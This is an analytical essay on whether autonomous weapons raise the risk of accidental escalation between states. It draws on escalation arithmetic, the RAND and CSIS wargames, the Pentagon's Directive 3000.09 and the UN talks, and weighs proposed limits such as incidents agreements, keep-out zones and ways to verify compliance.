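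In a second example, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in April 2011. Ordinary software can produce such a result. If one program always charged 25% more than the other, and the other matched it each time, a $100 book would pass $20 million after 55 rounds. One of the sellers eventually noticed and intervened before anyone bought the book, but drones could do damage before anyone noticed.

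The comparison shows that one participant can sometimes break a loop without help. Whether a military exchange dies out or grows depends on how many more shots each shot provokes. If four opposing vehicles can see each shot, and each has a 20% chance of firing back, then on average each shot provokes 0.8 more and the exchange ends after about five shots in total. If the chance is 40%, each shot provokes an average of 1.6 more, and a single false shot has about a 77% chance of starting an exchange that keeps growing until the vehicles run out of ammunition or targets.

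One side could stop this alone by programming its vehicles to fire back only 10% of the time, even if the other side stayed at 40%. Each shot at the cautious side would provoke 0.4 shots on average, and each of those would provoke 1.6. The number of shots would therefore shrink by about a third with every full round (0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64). But the cautious side would lose more vehicles if the attack were real, so it would be hard to persuade a commander who is competing for speed to accept this restraint.

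### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows how rare errors add up. Suppose there are 200 pairs of opposing vehicles within reach of each other, and each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of a false engagement, in which one vehicle fires without good reason. Over a 30-day crisis there are 6,000 pair-days, so the chance of at least one false engagement is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁶⁰⁰⁰,

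or about 6%. If a human reviews every decision to fire and stops nine in ten of the false ones, the chance falls to about 0.6%. No real data support these inputs, and the result changes greatly with them.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Original figures, no review | 5.8% |
| Review stops nine in ten | 0.6% |
| Review stops half | 3% |
| Error chance of 1 in 10,000, no review | 45% |
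| Twice as many vehicles on each side, no review | 21% |
| Errors always come in groups of 20, no review | 0.3% |

The error rate has the largest effect and is the hardest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 pair-days without a single false engagement. With 200 pairs, that would take just over four years. The result would apply only to the software they tested against, which would not be the rival's.

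The number of pairs depends on how the vehicles are deployed. Twenty vehicles facing ten make 200 pairs if every vehicle can reach every opponent. Doubling both fleets makes 800 pairs, so the risk grows faster than the number of vehicles. Keeping the fleets farther apart reduces the risk.

The basic calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Vehicles on the same side usually run the same software, so low sunlight or a faulty update could affect many of them at once. If errors came only in groups of 20 and the average number of errors stayed the same, incidents would be 20 times rarer. But in each incident, 20 vehicles would open fire together. This would look much more like a deliberate attack, and a human reviewer would have little chance of checking all 20 decisions in time.

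Nine in ten may be too optimistic for the reviewer. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence units fired on friendly aircraft, partly because of false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

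### The separate claim about surprise attack

The argument so far concerns fighting that nobody wants to start. Altmann and Sauer also argue that autonomous weapons would make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting. The attacker risks few of its own soldiers, the weapons can be cheap, and swarms are hard to defend against because they come from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these factors is radically new on its own, but think that together they create a strong incentive to attack first.

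Altmann and Sauer give the example of Perdix, an American micro-drone. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 of them, which made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. Fighter jets have released Perdix drones at 0.6 times the speed of sound, so larger aircraft can make up for the drones' short range by carrying them closer to a target. A drone that size can carry at most a few hundred grams, but this could be enough to damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake, or to kill a political leader. Like Rickli, Altmann and Sauer think that the mere possibility of such an attack on nuclear forces would increase distrust, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work.

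Operation Spiderweb later supported part of this claim by showing that a surprise attack with cheap drones can work. But it relied on human pilots and long preparation, and Ukraine was already at war, so the raid does not show that such drones would tempt a government to start a war.

Human review can prevent false engagements, but not a surprise attack that leaders have ordered. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument about escalation to cases where both rivals have autonomous weapons. If only one side has them, the other has no swarm that can react at machine speed.

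### RAND's game about a crisis in East Asia

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, examined how AI and autonomous weapons might affect conventional crises. It describes itself as exploratory and draws on a single wargame. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous weapons. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong says the designers wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could make a conflict escalate at machine speed too.

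Fukuda's 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the wargame's moves after China declared that it would impose its will on the region.

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| Japan and the United States exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings | China only watches |
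| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans are baffled, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and uses AI and ship-launched drones to keep civilian ships in port | An unmanned Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines | China shoots down their unmanned aircraft |
| Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine | The first people die |
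| China launches a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets | The fleets suffer damage and casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. Nobody used nuclear weapons.

Before the game, the designers wondered whether machines might destroy only each other while nobody cared. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game. This fits Lin-Greenberg's experiment, in which officers responded more harshly to the loss of a crew than to the loss of a drone. But in RAND's game, attacks on machines led to attacks on people. China may have seen little risk in attacking an unmanned cargo ship and unmanned aircraft, but Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine.

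RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but Fukuda's account supports that conclusion less strongly. None of the moves in the table depended on a reaction within seconds, and Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine only after several provocations. The escalation looks more like a series of misunderstandings than the split-second exchange that Altmann and Sauer describe. The blockade is the clearest example, because the Americans could not work out why an AI had sent one ship to one port.

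In RAND's explanation, escalation is less likely when humans make the decisions and mainly machines are on the battlefield, because people can reconsider and losing machines hurts less than losing people. It is most likely when machines decide and mainly humans are on the battlefield. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer combination, and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer combination also left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. A government that draws this lesson might delegate more decisions to machines to regain the initiative, as Work feared.

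Players also used autonomy settings as signals. Switching a ship's missile defences to fully autonomous signals to a rival that an attack will meet an immediate response. China chose only to watch the exercise, which could mean that the signal worked or that China did not understand it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If a captain turned a ship away to calm a crisis, the opposing software might classify the turn as a manoeuvre into a better firing position.

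### What one game can prove

A single game can reveal a path to war that its designers had not considered. Wong quotes the economist and RAND wargamer Thomas Schelling, who observed that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The one-ship blockade is such a discovery, and planners can now ask how they would recognise an AI's limited move and whom they would call about it.

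However, the game cannot show how likely escalation is. If a crisis escalates in the only game played, we can rule out only escalation probabilities below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The game also had no comparison group, so the same players might have escalated without any AI. Fukuda cautions that results depend on who takes part. Someone has to decide what an imaginary AI does, so its strange behaviour may reflect the designers' expectations about AI.

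In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson distinguish exploratory games from analytic games, which control the variables and are repeated often enough to test a hypothesis. If autonomous weapons raised the share of games that escalate from 20% to 40%, for example, researchers would need about 80 games with such weapons and 80 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

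### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, came closer to a controlled test. It criticized earlier claims about AI and escalation for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. In early 2023, CSIS ran two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had second-strike forces.

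CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group learned how much AI Purple used. Purple followed a script that escalated the conflict regardless of what the players did. The first round was a crisis without fighting. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base, killing as many as 20 of Orange's soldiers and four of Green's advisers. In the third, it attacked across the region with conventional weapons, hitting Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

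In the first round the two groups chose similar strategies. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military force alone. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the two later rounds. The only statistically significant difference was in the third round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a harsher conventional response. They hoped that a stronger response would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know.

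The experiment's design is too limited to support CSIS's claim that the results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Purple might have had AI in both groups, so the experiment compared knowing about a rival's AI with not knowing about it. It did not compare AI with no AI, a comparison CSIS suggests adding in future work. The sample was also so small that, if the groups were about equal in size, the experiment would probably have missed any difference between them smaller than the typical spread among players' answers.

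More importantly for Altmann and Sauer's argument, no autonomous weapon fired before a player could intervene. Players discussed each move and chose from a menu. Several worried that Purple's software would misread extra reconnaissance flights as preparation for an attack, but the script did not allow for this. The experiment is therefore better evidence about leaders in a slow crisis than about swarms in a fast one. Its finding about harsher responses does support the weaker claim that secrecy about AI can worsen a conflict.

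*Human vs. Machine* (2024), a larger experiment, compared the choices of 107 national security experts and players simulated by large language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. But it too tested how people and software choose in a crisis, not how two sides' weapons react to each other.

### RAND's tactical games

RAND also looked at why an army might want to remove human control. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game in which an American company (roughly 100 to 200 soldiers) fought Russian forces. They played one baseline game and one with AI. The rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles and allowed countermeasures such as jamming.

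Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. This supports the first step of Altmann and Sauer's argument, because a commander whose remotely operated vehicles keep failing has a good reason to remove the operator. But two games are too few to show how large the advantage over remote operation is, and its size depends on how effective the designers made the jamming.

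Players often used the robotic vehicles as bait, sending them forward to make the enemy fire and reveal its position. This is sensible once fighting has begun, but in a crisis it would mean deliberately provoking the first shot, and the rival might not know the vehicle was bait.

### Would armed forces deploy weapons they cannot control?

Michael Horowitz took a more cautious view of the danger in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* says the article starts from two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control. *Article Review 137* (Grauer 2020) explains that speed could reward whoever strikes first, but a government might hesitate because it may not know whether its own weapons will work or how the rival's weapons are programmed to respond.

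Such doubts answer the claim about surprise attack better than the one about false alarms. They can make a leader hesitate to attack, but software already on patrol will follow its instructions. The risk from false alarms depends on whether the military deploys such weapons at all.

Horowitz takes up that question in the 2026 article and argues that "militaries want their systems to work." A weapon that fires at the wrong target does not work well, and commanders also want to control when a conflict escalates. The difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption by the American armed forces. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, noting that fear of rapid friendly fire gives militaries a reason to keep humans involved in the decision.

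Militaries want reliable weapons but do not always get them, as the Patriot incidents showed. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and then, with experience, as much as its performance warrants. The danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious flaws. A war could also push them to deploy it early, as jamming has pushed Ukraine towards onboard guidance.

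Governments will differ in how they view human control. Horowitz points out that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, who might turn their weapons against the regime. Such a leader might prefer machines run by a few loyalists at headquarters. If one side in a crisis delegates decisions to machines for this reason, its rival may stop preferring human control.

Horowitz also stresses that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the dispute, because AI has only begun to enter nuclear forces. The extra time AI could give leaders would help only if they used it to check whether an attack is real, not to prepare a faster response.

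### Does one technology cause deterrence to fail?

*Disrupting Deterrence*, a later RAND study by Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, gives another reason for caution. It examined eight emerging technologies and found that a single technology is typically "an enabler, not a prime cause" of deterrence failure. Small improvements in capability rarely decide whether a state attacks. Grauer reports that Caitlin Talmadge found something similar when she studied new nuclear and targeting technologies during the Cold War. These technologies rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves, but they could speed up escalation that political and military decisions had already set in motion.

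On this view, the 6% in the estimate is the chance of a false engagement, not the chance of war. If a false engagement had a 1% chance of starting a war in calm times, the chance of war over the 30 days would be about 0.06%. If it had a 20% chance during a severe crisis, the chance of war would be about 1.2%. The software would be equally faulty in both cases, but during the crisis each government would already expect an attack.

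However, Mazarr and colleagues find that interacting forms of automation carry "very significant risks", especially for stability. Johnson similarly expects AI to matter mainly by strengthening other destabilising weapons and speeding up war. Altmann and Sauer's argument is about this kind of interaction, so the finding about single technologies does little to refute it.

Mazarr and colleagues think Taiwan and the South China Sea are where new technology most realistically threatens American deterrence. Both are close to waters where China probably keeps its missile submarines. If drones there exchanged fire by mistake and damaged a radar or communications link that also served China's nuclear forces, Beijing would have to judge whether the damage was accidental, and it would have less information than before the shooting began.

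## Rules proposed to limit the risks

Most existing rules on military autonomy concern the decision to use a weapon, or how armed forces test the weapon before using it. They do little to limit where an unmanned vehicle may go, although an unarmed vehicle near a missile submarine could be as alarming as an armed one elsewhere.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
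| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | In force, under revision | Approval, testing and use of autonomous weapons |
| Political Declaration | About 60 states | Not legally binding | Development and use of military AI |
| US–China statement | United States and China | Not legally binding | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN instrument | Up to 128 states | Unwritten, legal force undecided | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves |
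| Autonomous incidents agreement | Rivals that sign | Proposal | Misreading of accidents |
| Keep-out zones | Navies that accept them | Proposal | Where unmanned vehicles may go |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear forces | States that sign | Proposal | What autonomous weapons may attack |

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US Department of Defense, including the armed forces. It requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by three senior officials before formal development, and another before fielding. Testing must show that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected opposition change substantially.

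These requirements mainly address accidental escalation. Their exemptions leave out several of the situations that matter most for stability:

- The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so an unmanned submarine could trail a missile submarine without any review.
- It also excludes mines, which a navy might lay outside a rival's submarine base.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles against other machines need testing but no senior review. Two swarms shooting at each other, the case that worries Altmann and Sauer, could fall under this exemption.

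The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", a need most likely to arise in a crisis. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the policy makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is.

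The White House order signed on 5 June 2026 calls for the directive to be updated by 3 September. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor a submerged vehicle that is out of contact, so the Pentagon will have to decide whether limits programmed in before departure count as control.

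A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent a hasty rewrite from weakening the safeguards. Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might trick a badly tested weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases. A rival could use the same method to start a clash between two other states, which might then blame each other.

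DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. This secrecy makes the directive less reassuring to a rival. A defence bill before Congress would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Those reports would go to Congress, so they could reassure a rival only if Congress published them.

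Suppliers can also set limits, but the Pentagon has resisted this. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June order also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on.

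### Pledges on military AI and nuclear launch

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. Under it, governments should test military AI thoroughly, train its users, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is meant to prevent the same accidents as the directive, but it covers more countries and has no legal force. Russia and China had not endorsed it by late 2024, so it did not cover the rivals whose forces American vehicles are most likely to meet.

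In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out software that launches a nuclear attack by itself, but it does not limit conventional drones that threaten nuclear forces. It has no inspections or definitions, and it does not bind Russia, which is developing Poseidon.

American policy had gone further in 2022, when the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" arguably covers early warning, where a false alarm could lead a president to order an attack. A government could keep the narrower 2024 promise even if a person approved a launch because of a machine's mistake.

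The June 2026 order also cancelled the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear steps. The cancellation removes one public commitment that a rival could cite. It does not show that the United States has abandoned human control, because the statement with China is separate and the new order has a classified annex.

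Horowitz suggests that countries agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launch while remaining free to use AI to recognise patterns in early-warning data. The agreement would regulate "dead hand" systems such as the Soviet Perimeter. However, a country that expects an attack to kill its leaders has the strongest reason to want an automatic trigger, so it may refuse to sign.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

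The main treaty talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* calls the agreed definition a first step towards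 talks on a possible treaty.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations on binding rules. The conference did not agree, and on 21 November it gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The members will decide later whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

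The new mandate is a small advance because the experts now have to write an instrument, not only its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

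Even a binding protocol might do little for nuclear stability, because the CCW exists to protect civilians and soldiers from inhumane weapons. An autonomous attack on an isolated early-warning radar could be lawful and kill no civilians, yet convince a government that a nuclear strike was coming. An unarmed vehicle that trails a missile submarine also falls outside the December 2025 definition, because it does not engage a target.

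### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement to address accidents. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their warships clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and warn of dangerous activities. Their officers also met regularly to discuss incidents. According to Horowitz, the 1972 agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

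The new version would create a forum in which governments notify each other of the autonomous systems they deploy and share information about them. China and the United States could build it on their existing talks about maritime incidents. It would help most with drones and surface vessels that a rival can already see. The American glider that China seized in 2016, for example, might have carried an agreed identification signal, and the agreement could have set a procedure for returning it.

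Notification could make a rival more likely to believe that a reported intrusion was an accident, but it would also make the rival more suspicious of unreported ones. In the earlier example of a border that autonomous vehicles sometimes cross by mistake, about 53% of the vehicles that a rival found on its side were there deliberately. Suppose that a government promptly reports 80% of its mistakes and falsely reports 20% of its deliberate intrusions as mistakes. The probability that an intrusion is deliberate then falls to about 22% when the government reports it as a mistake and rises to 82% when it does not. If the government reports deliberate intrusions as mistakes at the same rate as it reports real mistakes, a report does not change the probability.

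Prompt reporting is difficult for unmanned submarines, because a vehicle that has misjudged its position cannot detect that it has an error to report, and its government may not hear from it until the next day. A navy may also refuse to disclose a submarine whose mission depends on secrecy. A reporting agreement would therefore need to give governments time to report and avoid treating a late report as proof of intent.

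Horowitz acknowledges other limits. The agreement would work best in peacetime, so it would probably have had little effect on the captures claimed near Hormuz in 2026. Sharing information could also reveal what a system can do, or help a rival improve its own. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would share safety techniques without adding military capability, but says it is unclear how to do this technically.

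### Keep-out zones and protected targets

Keep-out zones would bar unmanned vehicles from waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol or leave port. A navy could declare such zones alone or agree on them with its rival. The zones would reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, but crewed submarines and satellites could still search the same waters unless the agreement covered them too.

The zone would be fairly simple to build into planning software as a hard limit, but the vehicle would need a safety margin of perhaps 25 kilometres to allow for a day's drift in an unexpected current. Adding that margin on every side enlarges a square zone 1,000 kilometres across by only about 10%, but it more than doubles the area of a 100-kilometre square outside a port. Without more frequent position fixes to reduce the margin, a small zone therefore closes off far more water than it protects.

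Announcing a zone also reveals where the submarines are, so a rival that broke the agreement would have a much smaller area to search. Russia and China would lose little, because outsiders already know roughly where their bastions are. The United States would be unwise to announce patrol areas in the open ocean, but zones outside its submarine ports would reveal nothing new.

The drawbacks differ as well. The United States would lose some of its ability to hunt Chinese attack submarines, because they could shelter in a zone meant for missile submarines. It might accept this if China kept its own vehicles away from American ports, but leaders would have to decide whether the zones still applied once a war had begun.

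A third proposal would ban attacks on nuclear forces by autonomous weapons. States would promise not to let software select missile submarines, mobile launchers, nuclear bombers or their command links as targets. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities is a partial precedent. The two countries exchange lists of these facilities every January, which they can do because the sites are fixed. States could not share submarine positions in the same way, because missile submarines depend on staying hidden.

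Operation Spiderweb shows two problems with a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear forces. The Russian bombers were launching conventional missiles at Ukraine, which would hardly have agreed to spare them just because they could also carry nuclear weapons. People also flew most of the drones, so the ban would not have covered most of the raid, even though a government is no safer if it loses half of its nuclear forces to remotely piloted drones rather than autonomous ones.

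The ban would be more useful under water, where an armed vehicle may have to decide alone whether to fire. Designers could program the vehicle to hold fire whenever it cannot rule out that a contact is a missile submarine. With current sensors, it might then hold fire against most submarines, so navies that rely on such vehicles would resist the rule.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos or measure the launch tubes on a submarine, but Horowitz notes that a system's level of autonomy is not directly observable. If policy alone requires an operator's approval, as in Just Security's example of the Altius, two identical drones could have different legal status. Even if an inspector saw a drone wait for permission, its owner could later load software that does not wait.

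Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a vehicle's approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again on a later visit. A match would show that the vehicle had the same program on both visits, but not what happened in between or what other vehicles carry. States would also be reluctant to let inspectors read the program itself, since a rival who knows how the planner works can set traps for it.

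Altmann and Sauer suggest checking how states have used their weapons. A tamper-proof recorder would store the sensor data and the operator's commands during an attack, so that a government could later prove to an international body that a person had been in control. The government could keep the recording secret and deposit only its digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later changes to the recording.

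The recorder has several weaknesses:

- It provides evidence after an attack, so it cannot stop two swarms that are already exchanging fire.
- It shows that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator had enough time or information to judge the target.
- A one-way attack drone destroys its own recorder. The operator's station can keep a copy, but only for as long as the link works, and software is most likely to act alone when the link fails.
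- A recording can reveal how well the vehicle's sensors work.
- A state can keep a second fleet without recorders.

Missing recordings can keep inspectors from finding attacks made without human approval. Suppose a state carries out 200 attacks, ten of them without human approval, and inspectors examine 20 recordings at random. They have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the state can plausibly claim that the ten recorders were lost in combat, the chance falls to zero.

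Compliance with keep-out zones is easier to check than compliance with limits on software, because a rival needs to find only one vehicle inside the zone and does not have to know how its planner works. However, vehicles can be hard to detect, especially under water, and publishing the evidence may reveal where the rival keeps its sensors.

### The case for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban, or of a treaty that combines bans with strict limits, argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions. JURIST reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in defense of the seven-state proposal, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." ABC News reports that many campaigners also want rules before such weapons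 become too common to regulate easily.

These reasons are mostly humanitarian and practical. Altmann and Sauer add that a ban could help stability by preventing an arms race in weapons that react faster than people can intervene. For this reason, they think human control is worth keeping even if machines learn to follow the laws of war perfectly.

Russia maintains that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and has argued that the Geneva talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its own policy permits autonomous weapons that pass a review, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for that policy, as calling this "fundamental approach" sound. The points in Horowitz's 2026 article about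 unobservable autonomy and the temptation facing insecure states explain why a ban would be hard to enforce, though the article does not argue against one.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By November it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But it would not bind the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear forces, unless they joined.

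Much of the disagreement is about whether a ban that nobody can fully verify is better than none. If cheating has only a 10% chance of discovery, a state that weighs only the gain against the penalty will be deterred only if the penalty is more than nine times as large as the gain. In a war over Taiwan, hardly any penalty would be that large. But a state that cheats must hide its training as well as its software. Large exercises with fully autonomous swarms would be hard to conceal from satellites and defectors, and a military that cannot practise with a weapon has less reason to trust it in a crisis. A ban could therefore slow the adoption of swarms even if some states secretly kept the software for them. It would do much less about a single unmanned submarine, which a navy can test out of sight.
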